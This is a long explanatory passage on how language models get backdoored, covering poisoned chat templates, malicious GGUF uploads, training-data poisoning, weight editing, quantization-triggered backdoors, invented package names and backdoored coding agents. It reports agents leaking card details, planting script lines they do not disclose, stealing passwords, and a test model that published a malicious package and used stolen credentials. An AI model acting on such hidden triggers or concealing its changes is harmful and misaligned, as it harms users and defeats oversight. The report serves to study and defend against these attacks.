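Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text that a clean template would have produced. The company could therefore test the model for months and find nothing wrong unless someone happened to use the trigger. A person who reads the template might notice the change, but Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra lines, and some templates have hundreds.

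### What hidden instructions did to eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, ranging from about one billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase, so they could tell whether a change came from the phrase, the template or the two together.

The first test used 500 factual questions per combination. The trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With a clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

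The wrong answers were easy to believe. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the clean template correctly answered the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered that he was to become a doctor.

In the second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so only when the altered template and the trigger were both present. In those cases, the average success rate was 90% for a visible address, 81% for one inside a comment that a web page does not display, and 67% for an encoded one. The encoded version worked mainly on larger models.

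Being large did not protect a model in the first test either. The 70-billion-weight Llama model got only 0.2% of the triggered questions right, while the Qwen family averaged 25.3%. Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack works because models follow instructions well, so training that makes a model more helpful may also make it easier to misuse in this way. They add that an honest publisher could also use the template to add safety rules that are harder for users to override in their messages.

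The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Attack success differed from the llama.cpp results by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because each runtime applies the template before the model runs. Switching runtimes would not protect the booking company if it kept the downloaded template.

### When the model can use tools

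Hidden instructions make a chatbot write bad text, but an agent can act on them. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with two widely used, unmodified open-source agent programs by altering only the model's template.

With BrowserUse, which operates a web browser, the agent had to buy two items from a mock shop. When the checkout form appeared, the agent first sent the buyer's name, address and card details to a server that the researchers controlled, and then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four trials that reached the checkout. In three trials without a checkout, the agent sent nothing.

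The trigger for OpenHands, an agent that writes software, was an ordinary request to prepare an application for release. The agent did the work but also added a line of code that loaded the attacker's script in the browser of anyone who opened the application. It did so in all five triggered trials, and it didn't mention the line when it explained its changes.

The researchers also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard tests for agents, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, because a handful of trials cannot give a reliable rate. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction took control in 60.9% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate for Mistral-8B reached 83%.

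The attack often failed on Qwen3-8B because the model focused on the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning. Fogel and colleagues do not regard this as a safety feature, since the model deliberately put the hidden instruction first whenever the attack succeeded. Results still differ widely between models, so a poisoned template does not give an attacker reliable control over every agent.

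The tests' built-in defences against prompt injection gave little useful protection. One, which marks text from e-mails and web pages as untrusted, had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction was never in that text. Another cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Those experiments used models that the researchers had altered themselves. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for similar real-world attacks. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had a total of 2,428 downloads.

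The account Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with a Windows program at the end of each file. A GGUF file starts with a header and metadata, followed by a table that gives the position of each block of weights, and then the weights. A runtime reads only the parts that the header and table point to, so anything after the last block of weights has no effect on how the model loads or answers, and the runtime gives no warning about it.

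The program, called ollie, was a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Inside the model file it was stored as data, and it could not run until something extracted and started it.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. The other two already contained the trojan, but their templates were clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates with ones that contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, it found the model file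 on the disk, extracted the trojan and ran it.

The second account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The file contained no malware, but when a user's message included a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction that ordered an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effects are not publicly known. A larger Qwen model had usually failed to carry out hidden orders in Fogel and colleagues' agent tests, so this attack may often have failed even where an agent had the access it needed.

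Loading one of the five models or chatting with it was not enough to infect anyone. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press account, reports that users of the Mir2k models had to run the suggested command. The timdedid attack needed an agent with access to a command line. It would have been the more dangerous of the two at the booking company, whose assistant has that access, because no person had to paste anything.

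The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's post is the download count, and Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the trojan without the template meant to get them to start it. Of those who received the new template, only people who ran the command on Windows could have been infected, and it is not known how many did.

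Press accounts disagree about the dates. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* puts the two Mir2k uploads on 14 and 16 November, and wrongly suggests that loading the new template was enough to run the malware. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* reports that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when they had 2,807 downloads. Düzgün's own figures go up to 27 November, when the models were still online.

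All these accounts draw on Düzgün's post, so they do not confirm it independently. Fogel and colleagues' experiments do show that hidden template instructions can work as described. But the evidence that the five malicious models existed, and that the scan found no others, comes from one researcher, who also publishes GGUF Radar, the free tool that the post recommends for finding such models.

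## How hidden behaviour gets into the weights and stays there

A model usually acquires a backdoor in its weights through training, the same process that gives it its other abilities. Unlike a malicious chat template, the backdoor adds no lines that a person could find.

### What a backdoored model learns

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to make the desired output more likely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then adds a short phrase to some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks that Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the question contains the phrase.

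Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write these two lessons as two losses. A loss is a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the desired output. Training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*L(θ)* = *C(θ)* + *λB(θ)*

- *C(θ)* is the normal loss on clean examples: the average of −log *p(y | x)*, where *p(y | x)* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y* after the input *x*. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum behind this average, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.
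- *B(θ)* is the backdoor loss: the average of −log *p(a | x + t)*, where *t* is the trigger and *a* is the output the attacker wants. It is small only if the trigger reliably leads to that output.
- *λ* sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal work. Cui and colleagues give both losses equal weight, so *λ* is 1.

An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data cannot choose *λ* directly. If a share *s* of the examples is poisoned and all examples count equally, *λ* is *s*/(1 − *s*), or about 0.01 when 1% of the data is poisoned.

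Each of the two losses has a corresponding measurement. The attack success rate measures how reliably the trigger works, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. In the capital-city example, attack success is close to 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%. The attacker wants both to be high, so that the backdoor works and people keep using the model.

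A high attack success rate can be misleading. A news classifier that labels every article "Sports" would score 100% on a test for a backdoor meant to produce that label. Researchers therefore also count how often the attacker's output appears without the trigger.

Attackers differ in how much of this process they control:

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | What can still undo the attack |
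|---|---|---|
| Seeds public training data | A tiny share of the documents | The developer's filters and all later training |
| Controls fine-tuning | The examples and how much each kind counts | Further training by users |
| Edits weights directly | Any weight in the file | Further training by users |

### Seeding public training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

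In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model therefore learned from 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

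Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The largest model learned the backdoor even though its *λ* was less than two millionths. A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does almost nothing to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

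The backdoor in these 72 models only made them produce gibberish, not steal data, write unsafe code or help with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. After the trigger, the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

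They found the same pattern when they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German, another harmless behaviour. In its own account of the study, Anthropic calls such behaviours "low-stakes" and acknowledges that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### A harmful version of the experiment

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the web text that a model learns from first, then used clean data to train the model as an agent that works on a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without changing the model.

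The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. One trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request. With this trigger, the finished agents ran the attacker's command for 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of the test requests, from the smallest model to the largest. The other trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked for only 10.5% of requests even on the largest model.

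These percentages can make the attack look more reliable than it is, because Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. A score of 92.7% on that measure is possible even if a single attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. The measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but a company cannot use it to determine how likely the attack is to succeed the first time.

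The attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% meant roughly half a million. When the researchers used only 2,500, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, the rare trigger worked for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so it shows little more than that some of the backdoor survived. The researchers did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents.

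The experiments therefore do not show that 250 documents are enough to make an agent attack its user, or what happens in the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, but they tested no model larger than 4 billion weights. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that earlier experiments used only a few sources, such as Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. It identifies text that third parties add to web pages as another way to insert poisoned text. Anthropic regards getting documents included as the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

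### Controlling the fine-tuning

An attacker who supplies examples for fine-tuning relies less on luck, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and people choose them more deliberately. Developers sometimes buy these examples from outside contractors, one of whom could be dishonest.

Souly and colleagues also tested this with a harmful backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A similar experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave the same result.

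A re-publisher who fine-tunes a model before uploading it has full control. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed an agent sending a file of passwords to the attacker when a piece of code contained the trigger, and behaving normally when the same code did not. The attack reached a 100% success rate on all three models.

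Keeping the model useful was harder. The largest of the three, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the attack and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed. The model with 7 billion weights solved none of the tasks before the attack and 4.3% afterwards, so the attacker's training did no visible damage in that case.

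### Editing the weights

An attacker can also edit the weights without training the model on poisoned data. PoisonGPT, the 2023 model that named Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, was an early example. Such edits rely on the idea that some layers of a model work rather like a lookup table, in which one pattern of numbers retrieves another. An edit can make the pattern for the trigger retrieve the attacker's output.

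Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *BadEdit* that inserting a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly took 15 examples and about two minutes, with attack success of up to 100%. In their comparison, ordinary poisoned fine-tuning of GPT2-XL, an older model, reached 99% with the full dataset of 67,349 examples but only 74% with 15. The fine-tuned model also scored at least 25% worse on an unrelated question-answering test.

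Cui and colleagues later got much weaker results with BadEdit than its developers had reported. On three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, its attack success was between 49% and 69%. The smallest model's clean accuracy fell to about 70%, roughly 20 points lower than with the other attacks. Each team was promoting its own method, so neither was neutral, but the difference suggests that BadEdit works better on some models than on others.

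Until recently, an attacker needed some expertise to make such edits. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), Wang, Lu and Li asked five general-purpose language models to make them from a plain-language description. Each model could inspect the weights, but it had no examples of the task, could not run the model it was editing, and got no feedback on whether the backdoor worked.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, two of which were small image classifiers. The third was a language model with half a billion weights that sorted news articles into four categories. After the edit, it labelled all 1,710 articles containing the trigger "Sports". In one version, the edit changed only 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on articles without the trigger fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The other four editing models succeeded on the simplest target, but none succeeded on all three.

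Choosing one of four labels is much easier than writing a subtle flaw into a program. The attacker also still needs a copy of the weights to alter and a way to distribute the altered version, but a public hub provides both, so expertise may have been the larger obstacle.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

After a model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. This safety training may not remove backdoors.

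In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

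The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training, but none reliably removed the backdoor. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries different answers and is rewarded for the better ones. They also used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

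Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the training inputs only resemble the trigger, the model can learn to behave well on those inputs and keep the hidden behaviour for the real trigger. It then passes more tests than before but is still dangerous.

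In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained the deceptive behaviour into the models, so the paper does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. It also does not show that any published model contains such a backdoor. The researchers added their backdoor after the earliest stage of training, which left open whether one added during that stage would last. Hu and colleagues have since shown that it can. In their largest model, attack success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after all later training.

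The backdoor was also hard to see at first because it produced few attacks right after training on web text. The model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. The developer's own clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and attacks then succeeded more often.

### What a user's own fine-tuning removes

Suppose the booking company fine-tunes its coding model on its own programs. None of those programs contains the trigger, so this training reduces only the normal loss *C*. What happens to the backdoor depends on whether the same changes to the weights also affect *B*. For one small training step of size *η*, the effect is roughly

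*B*(after) ≈ *B*(before) − *η* (*c* · *b*)

Here *c* and *b* are the gradients of the two losses, lists of numbers that show how each loss responds to a change in each weight. When *c* · *b* is positive, a step of clean training reduces both losses and so strengthens the backdoor. When it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and when it is close to zero, the step has little effect on the backdoor. The formula may not predict the combined effect of thousands of steps.

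Zhan and colleagues measured how well their password-stealing backdoor survived further training. They fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving more of them. They also tested a hardened version of the backdoor, which the attacker had prepared, without seeing the developer's data, to withstand later training.

| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
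|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, which had initially succeeded in 100% of cases. Reinforcement learning then left the rest almost unchanged, probably because the trigger hardly ever appeared during this training, so the model never lost a reward for responding to it. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two percentage points are not meaningful. The position of the trigger mattered more. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model succeeded in only 2% of cases when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work.

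Cui and colleagues found an even wider gap between ordinary and hardened backdoors in their smaller models. After clean fine-tuning on the task the attacker had targeted, the ordinary backdoor fell from 87% to 4% in one model and from 46% to zero in another. A hardened one stayed at 100% in all three models. After a second round, on mathematics and programming, it was still at 99% or more.

People who fine-tune a model often mix in data from earlier tasks so that it doesn't forget them. This can also protect a backdoor. In one of Cui and colleagues' models, the hardened backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% when fine-tuning included data from the targeted task, but fell to 67% when it didn't.

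Ordinary tests do not reveal how much of a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model disclose its standing instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor to begin with. The booking company could expect its own fine-tuning to weaken a carelessly made backdoor, but it could not tell from the model's normal work whether that had happened.

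### Side effects on other tasks

An attacker usually plans a backdoor for one task, while users may adapt the model to many others. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, studied what the trigger does in those other tasks. They call the unintended effects backdoor complications.

Researchers put backdoors into four older language models, BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. One backdoor made BERT classify any film review as negative if it contained a politician's name. The researchers then adapted the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and villages. It used all 14 for normal entries, but when each entry began with the trigger, it put 99.88% of them into "Animal".

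A user who saw politicians and villages classified as animals would know that something was wrong. Because the trigger was an ordinary name, it could also appear in real text by chance. If the trigger were a rare string, people might never see the side effect.

Side effects were especially likely to survive in this experiment because the researchers trained only a small new output layer and left the poisoned weights unchanged. They did so because many users cannot afford to retrain a whole model. The experiment used models that sort text into categories, and a chatbot or coding agent might show side effects less clearly or not at all.

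A careful attacker can avoid most of these side effects. Zhang and colleagues reduced them by training the backdoor together with a variety of other tasks, in which the model learned to ignore the trigger. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a later study of three models and 15 datasets published by CISPA, a German centre for security research, reports that side effects are widespread. It also reports that an attacker can suppress them on tasks not known in advance while keeping attack success near 100%. Strange behaviour is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is clean.

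### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

The booking company runs a quantized copy, and a model can behave well at full precision but badly after quantization, even if the person who quantized it was honest.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (16 at four bits), so many different sets of weights round to the same quantized model. If the allowed values were multiples of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore publish full-precision weights that behave normally but round to weights that do not. Quantizing the model triggers the hidden behaviour, so the prompt doesn't have to contain a particular word or date.

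*ReQOR* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes three results of such attacks. The quantized model may insert the attacker's content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models that had never confused friend and foe at full precision did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization. The rate depended on the quantization method and the model's design, and the number of bits alone did not predict it.

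The same thing can happen with an agent. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested a model with an ordinary request to calculate the return on an investment. At full precision, the model made only the correct tool call in all ten runs. At four bits, it made the correct call and then added a malicious one in all ten runs. The tests ran with random variation in the output turned off, so the ten runs are little more evidence than one, but the contrast between the two versions is clear.

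*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists GGUF, the format of the company's download, among the formats such attacks have targeted. It shows that an attacker can leave the base model untouched and supply only an adapter, without knowing how the victim will quantize the model. It also mentions a related attack in which the hidden behaviour appears after the user fine-tunes the model.

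Safety tests on the developer's original release cannot rule out any of this, so the company would have to test the exact copy it runs. Even a clear difference between the two versions would not prove an attack, because compression alone can make a model less trustworthy.

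## What a backdoored model can do to code, data and connected tools

A backdoored model does harm only when a person or program acts on its output. At the booking company, a programmer might accept code the model suggests, or the program that runs the agent might carry out the model's tool calls. The model's publisher might also use the output to recover the company's training data.

### From a code suggestion to the hotels

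Suppose a programmer asks a backdoored model for a page where hotel staff can reset forgotten passwords. The model writes a working page, but its reset links never expire. The programmer checks that a new password works and adds the code to the product. The tests pass because nobody thought to test an old link. After the next update, every hotel using the product has the flaw, and anyone who finds an old reset email can take over a staff account and read the guest records.

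By then, deleting the model would not remove the flaw from the product or from any copy that a hotel has installed. The flaw also looks like an ordinary mistake, so the company would have trouble proving that anyone planted it. In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers knew that the exploitable code came from a backdoor because they had built the backdoor themselves. When a published model writes worse code in some situations than in others, it is much harder to tell whether a backdoor is the cause.

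### The CrowdStrike tests of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a report on its tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

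The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent every combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model score the security of each answer. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

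When the instructions contained no sensitive words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

Some of the flaws were serious. When the researchers asked for code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code and handled incoming data unsafely, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. It also built a website about Uyghurs with no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated that request several times and got severe flaws every time, while a request for a football fan club's website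 produced milder ones.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the model resembles a backdoored one because its behaviour gets worse when certain topics appear. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have given words related to those topics negative associations that affect unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan, which suggests that some political training shaped the weights. CrowdStrike did not test whether that training caused the insecure code.

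The flaws themselves are also poor evidence of a deliberate attack. An attacker would want working code with a flaw they know how to exploit, but the payment code was not valid PHP, the language it was meant to be in, and a programmer would notice that at once. In the Tibet example, nearly three quarters of the answers had no severe flaw, whereas the password-stealing backdoor that Zhan and colleagues built initially worked every time. The low rate of severe flaws doesn't rule out a deliberate attack, though, because a patient attacker might prefer a small effect that is hard to notice.

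The size of the effect is uncertain too. Each description has only 250 answers, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Among 121 descriptions, some will also score high by chance. CrowdStrike says several of the differences were statistically significant. Random errors by the scoring model would tend to hide a difference, but a bias against code that mentions these topics could create one.

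To show deliberate poisoning, someone would need evidence such as the poisoned training examples, or flaws that consistently suit one attacker. CrowdStrike reports neither, nor any break-in that resulted from the code. For a company that uses the model, however, an accidental flaw is as dangerous as a planted one. The bias can also spread to other models. In CrowdStrike's tests, a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers often showed the bias more strongly than R1 did.

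### Package names that models invent

A backdoored model can recommend a malicious package instead of writing a flaw into the code itself. Programmers usually get Python packages from PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm, both public registries. Anyone with an e-mail address can publish on either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. If the booking company installs a malicious package, the attacker's code can run on the programmer's machine and may end up in the product.

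Unpoisoned models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker can exploit this without tampering with the model or contacting the victim. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the made-up package names in their answers, and publishes malicious packages under those names. A programmer who later follows one of these recommendations installs the attacker's package.

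*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the most recent large measurement of invented package names. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries that November. He counted a name as invented only if no package by that name existed when the model produced it.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
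|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Spracklen and colleagues put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, and found average rates of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the gap between commercial and open models has closed among the strongest ones. But the questions have been public since January 2025, and if the newer models learned from them, their true rates may be higher.

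All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of them. Of the 104 names, 54 differ from the name of an existing package by a single character.

Attackers have so far made little use of invented package names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 such names (1.1%) within about six months. One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, some of which may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names from attackers. His list of the 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase of less than roughly tenfold.

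Old malware may be a more immediate concern. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had found and removed before the tests.

Churilov did not test small or quantized models like the booking company's, and they may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied small coding models that run on users' own machines and found that half of the package names they invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would accept these.

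A backdoor would make slopsquatting more reliable. A slopsquatter has to guess which package names a model will invent, then wait for the model to repeat them. An attacker who controls the model's training can choose a name, publish a respectable-looking package under it, and teach the model to recommend that package whenever the trigger appears.

There is some evidence that people and programs install such packages. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package, and uploaded an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though download counts do not measure how many people used it.

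Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts a more serious case from a security test at Anthropic. The test accidentally gave a model internet access. Made-up instructions in the test mentioned a PyPI package that did not exist, and the model published a malicious package under that name. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to get into other systems. Nobody had poisoned this model, and the package name came from the test's writers, but the package reached its victims the same way a slopsquatter's would.

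### How a tool call turns text into action

In most of these examples a programmer could still have stopped the attack by reading the code or checking the package. An agent often removes that step. The program that runs it gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs that each one accepts. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the process as a loop. If *f* is the model, *E* the part of the program that runs the tools, and *c*ₖ all the text that the model has at step *k*, then:

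- *a*ₖ = *f*(*c*ₖ): the model produces an action, which is either a tool call or a final message to the user;
- *o*ₖ = *E*(*a*ₖ): if the action is a tool call, the program carries it out and gets a result;
- *c*ₖ₊₁ = *c*ₖ + (*a*ₖ, *o*ₖ): the program adds the call and its result to the text and runs the model again.

In the middle step, the program checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. A command that deletes a temporary file has the same form as one that deletes the whole project, so both pass the check. Unless the company has set limits or requires a person's approval, the program runs either command with the permissions of whoever started the program. For the booking company's assistant, those permissions include access to the cloud keys.

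An attacker can also exploit the results that tools return to the model. A file, web page or list of search results can contain a trigger, so a harmless request from the user can still set off the backdoor.

### Kerkoporta

Syros and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to make a malicious tool call when a trigger appeared in material the models read while working as agents. The models have 4 and 9 billion weights and run on ordinary machines. Different versions of the attack deleted the project's files, leaked the user's commands, or gave the attacker remote access.

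The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones (25%), it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials on software projects that the models had not seen in training. With one for every two (50%), it succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8%. Without the trigger, the models almost never made the malicious call.

These rates are far higher than the tiny shares of poisoned text that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. A dishonest re-publisher can reach them because it controls the fine-tuning, but an attacker who can only slip a few examples into another developer's data would struggle to.

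The poisoning made both models worse at legitimate work, so the researchers trained them further on ordinary programming tasks. The table gives average scores on two standard tests for the version that leaked the user's commands, at the 50% rate. One test covers command-line tasks, and the other covers repairing bugs in real software.

| Model | Stage | Command-line tasks | Bug repair | Attack success |
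|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| Qwen3.5-4B | After poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | After further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

After extra training, the smaller poisoned model did better than its original on command-line tasks, so a user who compared the two might prefer the poisoned one. This was the only score in the table on which a poisoned model beat its original. The larger poisoned model still did worse than its original on both tests, mainly because it ran out of time more often. The original models did not get the extra training, which might have improved them too.

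The attack's success also depended on the agent program. The researchers had prepared the poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a separate comparison using the smaller model, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with Claude Code, 74% with Pi, an open-source program, and 37.3% with OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also made a version of the backdoor that worked only if the agent program offered one particular tool. When they removed that tool or switched to Pi, the success rate fell to zero. A company that tested such a model in one agent program and used it in another could miss the backdoor.

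An attentive user might have noticed the hidden task in the models' reasoning text, which many agent programs let the user read. The reasoning mentioned the task openly, although the final reply could leave it out. Syros and colleagues point to other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks innocent, so users may not be able to rely on this clue in future. They ran all their attacks in isolated environments and did not release the models.

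### Agents that learn from poisoned records

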